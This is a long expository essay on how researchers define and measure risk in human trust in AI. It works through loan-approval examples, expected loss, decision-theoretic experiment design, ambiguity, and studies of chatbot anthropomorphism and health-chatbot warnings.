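A risk label can be reasonable for a kind of decision even if the person being studied doesn't face that risk. Scharowski and colleagues tested a trust questionnaire by showing 1,485 people two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work and the other fail. The working car drove safely through a city, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The working chatbot answered basic questions correctly, and the failing chatbot claimed that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The researchers labelled the car high-risk and the chatbot low-risk because of the potential consequences, but participants only watched the systems on video.

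Viewers then rated how risky the scenario was, from 0 to 100. The car averaged 64 and the chatbot 27, so overall the ratings matched the labels. But whether the AI worked made a larger difference. The chatbot averaged 8 when it worked and 46 when it failed, and the car averaged 39 when it worked and 89 when it failed. The 747 people who saw the working car also saw the failing chatbot, and on average they rated the "low-risk" chatbot as riskier. Their ratings of the chatbot varied widely, perhaps because some thought only about the trivial questions in the video and others imagined asking it something important.

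Scharowski and colleagues included a high-risk scenario because they consider vulnerability and risk necessary for trust. But people watching a car on a screen aren't vulnerable to it. The pedestrian in the video wasn't in danger either, since the scene was staged, as the researchers explained afterwards. Even if it had been real, the car would have endangered the pedestrian, not the viewers, whose trust the questionnaire measured.

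The viewers' trust depended almost entirely on whether the AI worked. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust at 4.1 for the working car, 4.6 for the working chatbot, and about 2 for each failing system. The high-risk label therefore made little difference to trust in this experiment. The viewers faced no real danger, which might have made more of a difference.

This gap between the label and the participant is probably common. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them used novices, who don't make such decisions for a living.

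### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) describes where a risk comes from more precisely, using a division from disaster research into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of possible harm, such as a volcanic eruption, and its description includes its severity and likelihood. Exposure is the people and things the eruption could harm. Vulnerability is how badly it would affect them, which depends on preparations such as shelters and evacuation plans. Risk requires all three, so an eruption on an island with no people or property poses no risk.

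In definitions of trust, a person is "vulnerable" if she is exposed to a loss at all. Zanotti and colleagues use the word slightly differently, so that two people exposed to the same event can be vulnerable to different degrees. "Susceptibility" is a clearer word for this second meaning.

An AI system can be risky because of any of the three parts of risk. A system that detects skin cancer is a serious hazard, because a patient could die if it misses a tumour. A system that recommends videos or products usually does much less harm to any one person, but it influences almost everyone on a large platform, so exposure is very high. Social robots that keep older people company or help to teach autistic children reach few people and are unlikely to injure them, but those people may be highly susceptible to harm. A domain label mostly captures the hazard, so recommending videos looks harmless when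 it is classed as leisure.

The same analysis applies to a loan. Suppose an AI system estimates that an applicant has a 40 percent chance of defaulting on a $10,000 loan and recommends refusing it, although he would repay. The hazard is a mistaken refusal. The applicant is exposed to it, as is anyone who depends on his income. If he wants the money for a newer car and another bank will lend it to him, he isn't very susceptible. If he needs it to repair the van he works from and no other bank will lend to him, he could lose his livelihood.

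The bank is also exposed, because it would lose the interest on a good loan, but the loss would barely affect it. The loan officer is exposed only if the refusal could count against her. If the bank never reviews refusals and she doesn't mind making a mistake, the decision carries no risk for her, even if it ruins the applicant.

The bank can also reduce each part of the risk in a different way. It could reduce the hazard by improving the model so that it makes fewer mistakes. It could reduce exposure by using the model only for applicants who resemble the bank's past borrowers. It could also offer a quick appeal to people it refuses, so that a mistake does them less harm. The bank can learn from a "high-risk" label that it should be careful, but not which of these steps to take.

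Separating hazard from susceptibility answers the objection that domains are too mixed. Diagnosing cancer and annotating notes differ mainly in hazard, because a missed tumour is usually much worse than a badly annotated note. Two $10,000 loans may differ mainly in how susceptible the applicants are. Researchers can describe these differences without arguing over whether medicine or lending is high-risk as a whole.

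The split doesn't settle whose risk matters for trust. It makes researchers name who is exposed, which would have revealed the problem with the car video, but it gives them no reason to choose the officer over the applicant or the bank. Zanotti and colleagues want to reduce the harm that AI does in society, so they have good reason to count everyone. But the risk condition is about the person who trusts. On Jacovi and Miller's account, she also has to be aware of the risk, and someone can be exposed and highly susceptible without knowing it.

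The split doesn't make it easy to assess risk in advance either. People use the same language model to write poems, fix code and ask about their symptoms, so nobody can list all its hazards before its release. Zanotti and colleagues suggest releasing such systems to a limited number of users first, although they admit that some risks may appear only when many people use them. They also suggest limiting the use of language models in critical areas, such as medical diagnosis, before anyone has identified the specific hazards. This is a return to labelling by domain, but it seems reasonable to be most careful where a failure could kill someone when nobody knows how a system will fail.

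The split also can't rank two decisions by risk when one has the greater hazard and the other the greater exposure. For example, a recommender system might waste a little of everyone's time, while a cancer detector might miss a few tumours. To say which is riskier, someone has to estimate how likely each harm is, how bad it is and how many people it would affect. Zanotti and colleagues keep the standard technical definition of risk, based on probability and severity, and use the split's three parts to analyse it.

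## Risk as expected loss

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. It puts wasted hours and missed tumours on a single scale. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) describes it as an attempt to quantify the total risk of a technological system. A probability alone can't do that; for example, an engineer may know how likely an electrical system is to fail but not how likely it is to start a fire.

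A decision-maker can also use expected loss, unlike a label, to choose between actions, by picking the one with the smallest expected loss. But she needs to know how likely and how bad every outcome would be, which is far more information than the description of the task that a label requires.

### The parts of a decision

The formula comes from statistical decision theory. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) combines it with ideas from information economics to define a decision problem. A person chooses an action while some fact about the world, called the state, is uncertain. Before choosing, she sees a signal, which is information correlated with the state. A scoring rule assigns a score to each combination of action and state.

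For the loan officer, the states are that the applicant would repay and that he would default. Her actions are to approve and to refuse, and the AI system's prediction is part of the signal. The prior probability of default is the share of the bank's applicants who default, which is all she would have to go on if she saw no signal. Suppose again that the bank loses $6,000 on a default and earns $900 in interest on a loan that the applicant repays. If we count interest the bank fails to earn as a loss, the losses are:

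| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $0 | $6,000 |
| Refuse | $900 | $0 |

Hullman and colleagues write the problem in terms of scores, which a person tries to make as high as possible. A loss is a score with the sign reversed. The expected loss of an action *a* is then:

Expected loss(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *v*) × L(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*

Here L(*a*, *s*) is the loss from action *a* in state *s*, and P(*s* | *v*) is the probability of that state once the officer has seen the signal *v*. If the probability of default is 8 percent, as the AI estimates, approving has an expected loss of $480 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.92 × $900, or $828. Refusing this applicant is therefore riskier, although most people would call it the safe choice. The expected losses are equal when the probability of default is about 13 percent, so the bank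 minimizes its expected loss by approving applicants below that figure and refusing those above it.

An AI that outputs an 8 percent probability of default gives the officer the probability she needs, provided it is well calibrated. If it only recommends refusal, she has to use Bayes' rule to work out what share of the applicants it recommends refusing would default. That share depends on how often the AI makes each kind of mistake and on the prior probability of default.

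### What an experiment has to state

Researchers often conclude that people relied on an AI too much or too little. Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can support such a conclusion only if participants could, in principle, have worked out the best decision from what they were told. In their view, someone who carried an umbrella on a day that turned out dry should be judged on whether carrying it was the best choice given the forecast and how bad it would be to get wet, not on the weather that followed.

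The right decision depends on the payoffs as well as the forecast. In the main example, people use an AI's prediction of delays to decide whether to book flights. A participant gains $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and loses $1 for booking a delayed one. She loses $0.50 for turning down a punctual flight and gains $0.80 for turning down a delayed one. She should therefore book only if the chance of delay is below about 36 percent. In a simpler version, every mistake costs $0.50, and the cutoff is 50 percent. Turning down a flight with a 40 percent chance of delay is right in the first version but wrong in the second. If the experimenters don't state the payoffs, participants have to guess them, and their guesses will differ.

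Leaving out the prior causes a less obvious problem. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which 500 people each judge whether 20 flights will be delayed, with the help of an AI that is 80 percent accurate. Those who also see explanations of the AI's predictions follow its wrong advice more often. The researchers in this imagined study conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, even though they never told the participants how many flights are delayed.

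Suppose that 10 in every 100 flights are delayed. The AI could reach 80 percent accuracy by catching 8 of those 10 and wrongly predicting delays for 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 warnings, or 31 percent, would be right, so under the simpler payoffs a participant should book despite a warning. If 50 in every 100 flights are delayed, an AI with the same accuracy could correctly classify 80 percent of the delayed flights and 80 percent of the others. Then 40 of its 50 warnings would be right, and the participant should heed them.

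The imaginary participants also see the AI's confidence score for each prediction. This could make the prior unnecessary, but only if the score is the probability that the prediction is correct, given the flight's features and the AI's prediction. The instructions call it "the model's confidence in its prediction," so it is unclear whether it is that probability.

### What the review found

To see how common these gaps are, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 of the studies in Lai and colleagues' survey, all published between 2018 and 2021. Seven asked only about perceptions or matters of taste, such as music recommendations. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Of those 39, seven gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in every condition, three did so in some conditions, and 25 did so in none. The remaining four reported too little to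 tell.

Only 10 of the 39 studies, or 26 percent, at least partly met the standard. The reviewers say that "at best, over 70%" gave participants no opportunity to do well, which seems to count the four unclear studies as failures. If those four are not counted as failures, the figure is 64 percent.

The scoring rules were also flawed. Twenty-five studies judged participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay, so a participant who maximized her pay could look biased. Fourteen paid everyone a flat amount. Some researchers judged answers against perfect accuracy when even an ideal decision-maker could not have achieved it. Others told participants how accurate the AI had been on test data and then showed them examples on which its accuracy was different.

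The counts are probably less precise than they look. Two of the reviewers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so most studies had only one coder. The sample is also several years old. But the gap is wide enough that a few disagreements over coding wouldn't close it.

Hullman and colleagues argue that experimenters shouldn't rely on what participants already know about flights or loans, because the experiment then also tests whether participants' prior beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. Someone who correctly believes that few flights at her local airport are delayed may do badly because the researcher chose a different sample. Their argument seems right for claims about bias but, as they acknowledge, doesn't apply to other claims. If researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI, and those with it are more accurate, the researchers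 can conclude that the AI improved accuracy even if nobody stated a prior, but not that the people without it decided badly.

When an experiment states the whole problem, researchers can start to ask what caused a poor decision. Hullman and colleagues name four possible sources of loss. An officer might refuse the 8 percent applicant because she thinks most applicants default (prior loss), misread the screen (receiver loss), saw the figure but barely changed her mind (updating loss), or believed it and still chose the costlier action (optimization loss). The bank would respond differently to each. A clearer display could help an officer who misreads the figure, but not one who reads it correctly and ignores it.

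*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies the same approach to people and AI systems working together. It compares the better average result of always following the AI or always following the person with the result an ideal decision-maker would get by using everything she knows to choose between them case by case. Suppose the bank loses an average of $500 per application if it always follows the AI, $560 if it always follows its officers, and $440 if it chooses ideally between them. Having both then saves up to $60 per application compared with always following the AI. The appropriate level of reliance is how often the ideal decision-maker would side with the AI when it and the officer disagree. This standard depends on what the officer could have known, so it avoids the problem of calling advice incorrect because one applicant defaulted.

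A decision problem can state a payoff and still not be worth studying. In another of Hullman and colleagues' examples, participants see election forecasts, decide whether to vote, and earn a bonus if their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and doesn't affect the simulation, so neither choice is better. If the researchers charge $0.25 for voting and explain how the simulation works, the best choice is not to vote, whatever the forecast.

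A well-defined decision need not involve trust either, because a participant may have nothing to lose personally even when the problem has a correct answer and a full set of probabilities. In a 2023 blog post, Hullman proposed much the same definition of a decision, and a reader asked whether judging a review to be positive or negative would count. She answered that it could, with the review's true sentiment as the uncertain state. Jacovi and Miller consider this same task too trivial to involve trust.

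### Two risks of $10

Suppose a bank uses one AI system to approve refunds and another to screen transfers for fraud. The refund system has a 10 percent chance of wrongly paying out $100 on each request. The fraud system has a 0.01 percent chance of letting through a fraudulent transfer of $100,000. Both have an expected loss of $10 per decision.

| | Refund system | Fraud system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss | 10% | 0.01% |
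| Expected loss | $10 | $10 |
| Standard deviation | $30 | About $1,000 |
| Worst case | $100 | $100,000 |
| Amount that losses exceed in no more than 1% of cases | $100 | $0 |

Other measures of risk distinguish the two systems. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected loss, and the standard deviation is its square root. For a single possible loss L with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)L², which is 900 for the refund system and 999,900 for the fraud system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, economists in the 1950s began using the standard deviation to measure the riskiness of investments. In 1970, Rothschild and Stiglitz proposed instead that a gamble becomes riskier when probability moves from the middle of the distribution to its extremes while the average stays the same. The fraud system is also riskier by this test, because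 moving probability from a $100 loss to either no loss or a $100,000 loss turns the refund system's gamble into the fraud system's.

The last row of the table reverses the order. It shows a measure common in banking, the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If "rarely" means 1 percent of the time, the fraud system appears to carry no risk. All of these measures are valid, but they summarize the same two distributions for different purposes.

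A defender of expected loss can reply that L doesn't have to be in dollars. If losing $100,000 would ruin someone, she may consider it far more than 1,000 times as bad as losing $100. Her expected loss is then much higher for the fraud system, and she doesn't need a second measure. Economists describe risk aversion similarly. In Hansson's example, a person values a 50 percent chance of winning €100 at only €30, because the second €50 matters less to her than the first.

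This repair is less convincing when the losses are lives. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second. If every death counts equally, minimizing expected loss requires choosing the risk to the fifty, even for someone who thinks it reasonable to take special care to avoid disasters. Minimizing expected loss also favours exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death over exposing a hundred people to a 1 percent chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than 1. Many people would consider that unfair to the one person, but expected loss doesn't account for who bears the risk unless someone builds it into the losses.

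The two systems become more alike over many decisions. Over a million decisions, the bank should expect to lose $10 million on each system. If the errors are independent, the refund system will make about 100,000 mistakes, and the standard deviation of its total loss will be only $30,000. The fraud system will make about 100 mistakes, with a standard deviation of about $1 million, so its total loss will usually be between $8 million and $12 million. A customer who makes one transfer will almost certainly not see the fraud system fail, but a bank that processes a million almost certainly will. The bank therefore has a stronger reason than the customer to care about expected loss.

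Independence is a strong assumption for an AI system, because the same model makes every prediction. Hansson describes a similar mistake about a factory with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion only if they fail independently, but a fire in the hall could destroy all of them. If a flaw in the fraud system affected every transfer at once, the bank's expected loss would still be $10 million, but it would face a 0.01 percent chance of losing $100 billion and a 99.99 percent chance of losing nothing.

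### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of these calculations start from known probabilities. The economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, argued that such probabilities often aren't available. Economists now usually call a situation with unknown probabilities ambiguous.

Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that ambiguity makes a practical difference, because many reasonable people don't behave as if they had made a best guess at the probabilities and calculated from it. EconPort, an online resource for economics experiments, gives a version of his example in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person who bets on the right colour wins $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think fewer than 30 balls are black.

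Now suppose she can bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow." Many of the same people prefer "black or yellow," which wins on exactly 60 balls. But this is the better bet only if more than 30 balls are black. No guess about the number of black balls fits both choices, so someone who chooses this way isn't minimizing expected loss under any probabilities. People seem to be choosing the bets with known odds, and Ellsberg considered this behaviour "deliberate and orderly" rather than confused.

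A new AI system often puts people in this position. The bank's applicants may not resemble those in its test data, and measuring an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000 takes many cases. Some failures appear only in use. Before car makers widely introduced airbags around 1990, safety engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured many people, most of them slightly, and engineers reduced these injuries by studying real accidents.

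Suppose the bank's developers can only say that a self-employed applicant's chance of default is between 4 and 20 percent. The expected loss is then between $240 and $1,200 from approving him, and between $720 and $864 from refusing him. An officer who uses the midpoint of 12 percent approves him, because the expected loss is $720 from approving and $792 from refusing. An officer who compares the highest expected loss for each action refuses him, because $1,200 is more than $864. The formula gives no basis for choosing between the two approaches.

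The bank could also limit the damage without estimating the probability any better. Engineers commonly build bridges to bear two or three times the load they predict, and Hansson points out that such margins protect against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. The bank could similarly lend self-employed applicants smaller amounts until it has seen how they repay.

### The perfectly reliable AI

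Defining risk as expected loss creates a stranger problem for trust. If an AI system wrongly clears 8 in every 100 applicants, and each mistake costs the bank $6,000, the risk of relying on it is $480 per loan. Reducing its mistakes to 1 in 100 lowers the risk to $60, and eliminating them lowers it to zero. But if trust requires risk, nobody can trust a system that is never wrong, even though no system could be more trustworthy.

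Philosophers already accept something like this about people. McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* (2020), writes that if we had a guarantee that others would come through for us, we would have no need to trust them. Her notes to the entry mention that Philip Pettit offers some opposition to this common view. Dormandy's survey of theories of trust, *Introduction* (2020), likewise reports that philosophers who think trust involves predicting that someone will come through tend to hold that the truster can't be certain of it. This view causes no trouble for trust between friends, who can't offer guarantees, but it is more awkward for AI, because developers are trying to get as close to a guarantee as they can.

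How awkward this is depends on how much risk trust requires. If any amount is enough, the problem arises only when the chance of error is exactly zero. If trust requires substantial risk, a system could become too reliable for trust to be possible long before it is perfect.

The argument also depends on what "perfectly reliable" means. A perfectly calibrated credit system can still give an applicant an 8 percent chance of default, and the officer who approves him still faces an expected loss of $480. This risk comes from the applicant, since the system has done everything it could be trusted to do. The officer is in the same position as the farmer who hears an accurate forecast and plants his crops anyway. On Jacovi and Miller's account, the undesirable event has to result from interacting with the AI. The paradox therefore concerns the part of the expected loss that comes from the AI's own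 failures, and a perfect system reduces that part to zero even when the outcome is uncertain.

One possible reply is to define risk as the size of the possible loss, whatever its probability, but this counts losses that can't occur. It makes relying on an AI for a $400,000 mortgage risky no matter how accurate the AI is. That fits the common view that trust matters more when more is at stake, but a mortgage error that the AI can't make is no more of a risk than poisoning by Hansson's grass snake. The definition also makes a system that is wrong once in a million cases as risky to follow as one that is wrong half the time, so it gives up most of the usefulness of expected loss.

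Jacovi and Miller's definition suggests a better reply, because it requires only that the loss be possible. A system that never makes a mistake might still have made one if an applicant's file had been slightly different, so relying on it would involve some risk, and trust would be possible. Only a system that could not fail under any circumstances would carry no risk, and no credit model is like that.

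But almost anything is possible. If every possibility counts, Luhmann's Sunday walker is taking a risk that a car will leave the road, and Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust no longer depends on how remote the danger is. Hansson describes a modal account of risk that could help. On this account, the less the world would have to change for a bad event to happen, the greater the risk. A wrong loan decision that would follow from one mistyped digit is a much closer possibility than one that would require several independent checks to fail on the same day. The account explains why some rare failures seem worth worrying about and others don't, but a bank couldn't calculate with it because, as Hansson notes, nobody has a clear way to define or measure how close a possibility is.

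The remaining reply is to calculate expected loss from the probability of error that the officer perceives. Even if the AI is perfect, she may not know it. If she thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it is wrong about a loan, she sees an expected loss of $120 and can trust the system. This fits how people learn about AI, since nobody starts out knowing a system's true error rate. It also fits ordinary reliance, which McLeod, following the philosopher Richard Holton, describes as planning on something happening without necessarily being certain that it will.

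But her trust now depends on a mistake. The more she learns about the perfect system, the less risk she perceives, until her trust becomes what Peters and Visser call confidence. Trust is supposed to be warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, but here her trust would end if she knew exactly how trustworthy the system was. The opposite mistake is worse. An officer who is certain that a bad system can't be wrong also perceives no risk, so on this view she doesn't trust it. We couldn't say that she trusts it too much, even though warnings about excessive trust are meant for people like her.

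Perceived probability also can't replace risk entirely. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) notes that some researchers define trust as a person's subjective probability that another party will perform an action, a definition that critics say ignores the risk of the task. A loan officer may be 98 percent sure of the AI's advice about both a $300 loan and a $400,000 mortgage, but she has good reason to treat them differently because the mortgage puts more money at risk.

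The best answer combines possibility with perception, as Jacovi and Miller do when they require only that the officer understand that the score "could theoretically" be wrong. She doesn't need to estimate how likely an error is, so she can trust a new system whose error rate nobody knows. She can also keep trusting a system after learning that its errors are very rare, as long as she still thinks they are possible. Expected loss can then help her decide whether to follow the advice without also determining whether she trusts it. This answer still has the problem that an officer who can't imagine the system being wrong doesn't count as trusting it. Relying on an AI that truly could not fail wouldn't count as trust either, but the officer would lose very little, since she could rely on it completely.

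## Risk as what the person relying on the AI perceives and could lose

Suppose a bank decides that defaults will count against its loan officers at their annual reviews, but forgets to tell them. Every loan that an officer approves on an AI system's recommendation now exposes her to a loss. Her attitude to the system stays the same because she doesn't know about the policy. At another bank, officers hear a false rumour that their bank has adopted the same policy. They have nothing to lose, but they start checking the system's recommendations more carefully.

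The contrast between the two banks is a good reason to define risk by what the person perceives. Trust is an attitude, and a danger can't shape someone's attitude if she is unaware of it. A "high-risk" label and the bank's expected loss on each loan would both be the same before and after the policy or the rumour, so neither would explain why only the second group of officers became more careful.

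The loss also has to matter to the person who relies on the AI, but it doesn't have to be money. If a loan officer would feel terrible about refusing a loan to someone who deserved it, she has something to lose even if the bank never finds out.

### Measuring perceived risk

Researchers can't calculate perceived risk from a system's error rate, so they have to ask people about it. The simplest method is a single question, such as "How risky is this?", but people can interpret it in several ways. *Toward an Integrated Assessment of Risk Perceptions*, which sets out to develop a short questionnaire, draws on four decades of psychological research that separates dread (how severe the consequences tend to be) from how much people know about a risk. It also separates personal risk from risk to society. A loan officer might think AI lending is dangerous for society but safe for her. Neither Ashoori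 and Weisz nor Scharowski and colleagues asked questions that show what respondents thought they themselves could lose.

General questionnaires exist, such as the questions that Ohio State University's *measuring risk perception* recommends. But the officer has at least two things to worry about, the loan and the AI system, and a general measure of danger would need adapting to assess each separately.

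Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022), in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, distinguish situational risk, which comes from the task, from relational risk, which comes from the partner, here the AI system. A $400,000 mortgage has more situational risk than a $300 loan, whichever system gives the advice, and an untested system has more relational risk than a proven one, whatever the size of the loan. For her doctoral thesis, Stuck developed and validated a psychological scale for each kind of risk. In lending, a researcher might measure situational risk by asking the loan officer how much she would lose if this loan went wrong, and relational risk by asking how likely she thinks the system is to lead her to approve a bad loan.

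Either risk can involve many kinds of loss. A chapter in the book *Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* covers nine: financial, performance, physical, psychological, social, time, ethical, privacy and security. An officer who follows bad advice might lose a bonus, her manager's respect, or an afternoon to redoing the paperwork. The chapter treats people's willingness to take risks separately, because two officers who see the same danger may still choose differently.

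Holthausen's *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* also uses the term "situational", but for a driver's trust in an automated car in a particular situation. A low score could mean that the driver sees danger on the road or that she doubts the car.

Stuck and colleagues report that little research has examined trust in automation together with risk. In that research, perceived situational risk affected what they call behavioural trust, which is closer to reliance. Perceived relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust.

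The second finding, that people trust less when they perceive more risk, is compatible with the risk condition, which says only that a person must perceive some risk in order to trust. Once an officer realises that the system could fail, she will trust it less the more likely she thinks a failure is. From the correlation alone, we would expect an officer who sees no relational risk to trust the system most, but by the risk condition she isn't trusting it.

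The relationship may also be strong partly because the questions about risk and trust overlap. Asking an officer whether the system is likely to let her down is close to asking whether she trusts it. Mayer and colleagues avoid this overlap by excluding doubts about the other party from what they call perceived risk, which makes it roughly the same as situational risk.

### Who could lose what

How much a loan officer risks by approving someone who defaults depends on how the bank treats her. Suppose it pays her a $20 bonus for each loan that the applicant repays and takes $380 from her pay for each default. The possible losses are then:

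| | Approved, but defaults | Refused, but would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $6,000 | $900 in interest |
| Officer | $380 | $20 bonus |
| Applicant | Debt and a damaged credit record | The loan and whatever he needed it for |

For the applicant with an 8 percent chance of default, the AI recommends approval. If the officer agrees, the bank gains $348 on average, but she loses $12 on average, because she has a 92 percent chance of gaining $20 and an 8 percent chance of losing $380. She might therefore refuse the loan even if she thinks the AI is perfectly calibrated. A researcher who saw only her refusal could mistake it for distrust of the AI, when the cause is the situational risk that the bank created by how it pays her.

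For the second applicant, the AI estimates a 40 percent chance of default and recommends refusal. If the officer follows this advice, she can lose at most a $20 bonus, while the applicant may lose a house or his livelihood. She can follow the advice with very little trust in the system because the applicant bears almost all the risk.

The same officer can therefore face quite different risks when using the same system, depending on what it recommends. An experiment that averages her agreement with the system across approvals and refusals would hide this difference.

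The applicant also faces a different relational risk from the officer's, because he deals with her and the bank rather than with the AI system. He may not know that they use one. If he doesn't, he can still trust the officer or the bank, but he can't trust or distrust the system, even though it may determine whether he gets the loan.

### What people say they could lose

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, asked seven people who build or manage AI systems and seven who had been the subject of decisions made with AI what trust in AI means. Of the seven decision subjects, five had applied for jobs, one for a loan, and one for access to services. The interviews lasted 50 minutes on average.

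Interviewees named perceived risk as a condition for trust, along with the expectation that the AI will help someone reach a goal. Several mentioned risks to health or money, while others described the risk as vulnerability or responsibility. One research manager said trust matters "when my physical integrity or money is at risk", and added that people find different things risky because they have different priorities.

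The interviewee who had applied for a loan said that recommendations on Tinder, a dating app, had made them feel vulnerable, because the algorithm seemed to rate them as ugly. Most lists of high-stakes domains would include loans and leave out dating apps. Vereschak and colleagues had recruited people from areas that count as risky under the European Union's proposed rules for AI, but concluded that the area of application alone doesn't show how risky a decision is for someone.

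Five interviewees added that a task has to be complex before trust matters. Two of them described a complex task as one where the person can't judge the quality of the AI's recommendation. This is similar to the effort scale that Jacovi and Miller used for datasets. It also helps explain relational risk, because an officer who can check a score herself in a minute has less to fear from a bad one.

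Some risks interviewees described came from people. One job applicant said that employers should at least tell applicants when they use AI, so that nobody loses a chance because they don't know how the system works. Another objected to mixing people and machines, because applicants can't tell whose judgment takes priority. A product manager who builds AI for business said the system's owner shouldn't recommend things for the company's benefit. An applicant who worries about this sees a relational risk, but from the company rather than the AI.

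These interviews are good evidence that people connect trust with risk when they define trust. They don't show that trust requires risk, since nobody tested what happens when risk is absent. The sample was also small and partly made up of contacts of colleagues and friends, and four of the seven decision subjects had a background in computing or engineering.

None of the fourteen interviewees spoke as a decision-maker, such as a loan officer, so the study doesn't show what people who receive AI advice think they could lose. Vereschak and colleagues cite research by Lockey and colleagues suggesting that experts may trust AI less when it challenges their professional skills, identity or reputation. A loan officer may feel threatened even when the AI is right, if its success makes her judgment look unnecessary.

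### A humanlike adviser

Perceived risk can also change with an AI system's design. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied whether people see less risk in a financial adviser that seems human. Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human qualities to things. The researchers had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had eight versions, which combined a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly or a machine-like style.

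After receiving a recommendation, participants rated how human the chatbot seemed. They also rated their cognitive trust, which concerns its competence, and their affective trust, which concerns its warmth. Finally, they answered a single question, on a seven-point scale, about how risky it would be to follow the recommendation.

The friendly style made the chatbot seem slightly more human than the machine-like style did (an average rating of 4.0 out of 7, against 3.7). The human name made no difference. None of the design features significantly affected either kind of trust.

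Participants who thought the chatbot seemed more human trusted it more, whichever version they saw. Among participants who found it equally human, those with more cognitive trust rated the risk lower, by about 0.3 points for each point of trust. Participants with more affective trust did not rate the risk lower, and in one analysis they rated it slightly higher.

Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing trust, but this is only one of the ways it can affect perceived risk. Overall, participants who found the chatbot more human rated its recommendation as slightly riskier. All the factors together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

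The study can't show which comes first either, because participants rated trust and risk in the same survey. People may see less risk because they think the chatbot is competent, or think it is competent because its recommendation seems safe. Confident people may also give favourable answers to both questions. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that trust reduces perceived risk.

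The single question about risk also combines the two kinds of risk that Stuck and colleagues separate. Someone might rate the recommendation as risky because shares can fall, even if she thinks the adviser is excellent. Someone else might consider the investment safe in general but doubt that the chatbot understood her finances. Participants who said they knew more about finance gave higher risk ratings, perhaps because they knew more about how investments lose money. Separate questions about the investment and the adviser would have shown which risk changed with trust.

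### Warnings about chatbots

If perceived risk affects trust, telling people about a danger should change how much they trust an AI system. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with chatbots that answer health questions in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They cite a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used such tools for health information or advice in the past year.

They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups, 384 people in total, first read cards that each named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question, and explained what was wrong with it. Some groups read about risks of chatbots in general and others about risks specific to health. Two of these four groups also learned how chatbots work and why this causes problems. Everyone then saw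 the same five conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

People who read the cards trusted chatbots less, averaging 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13 for the group that saw only the notice. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, but adding an explanation of how chatbots work made no significant difference. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer chatbots over a search engine for medical questions and for help with a condition such as arthritis. For emotional companionship, the cards didn't significantly change this preference.

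The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, which was another of their aims. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who learns that a chatbot can give dangerous advice about medicines still doesn't know which of its answers are dangerous.

Confidence isn't the same as skill, though, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became better at telling good answers from bad ones. Among people who saw only the notice, those who understood chatbots least trusted them more and were more confident about when to rely on them. Becoming less confident might have been an improvement for them. The cards were associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI and lower confidence among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking. These two results came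 from fifteen exploratory tests, so they need repeating.

The experiment gives stronger evidence about cause than the study of the financial adviser, because the people who read the cards were chosen at random. But it measured trust and confidence and included no scale of perceived risk. The cards may have lowered trust by making people see more danger, as the perceptual definition predicts. They may also have made chatbots seem less honest or caring, which would also have lowered scores on the trust questionnaire. A few questions about situational and relational risk before and after people read the cards would have helped separate these explanations.

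### Risks that people don't notice

The main objection to the perceptual definition is that people can be in danger without knowing it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a painkiller with her blood pressure tablets. The chatbot wrongly says she can, and she doesn't consider that it might be mistaken. She perceives no risk, so on this definition she faces none and isn't trusting the chatbot. Yet she may end up in hospital, and most people would say she trusted it too much.

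Such cases may be common. Zhou and colleagues cite research on teenagers who used chatbots with a vague sense of familiarity and did not consciously judge whether the answers were correct. The researchers called this "ambient trust", but Luhmann would probably have called it confidence. Vereschak and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted AI too much in financial decisions because they saw it as a higher authority.

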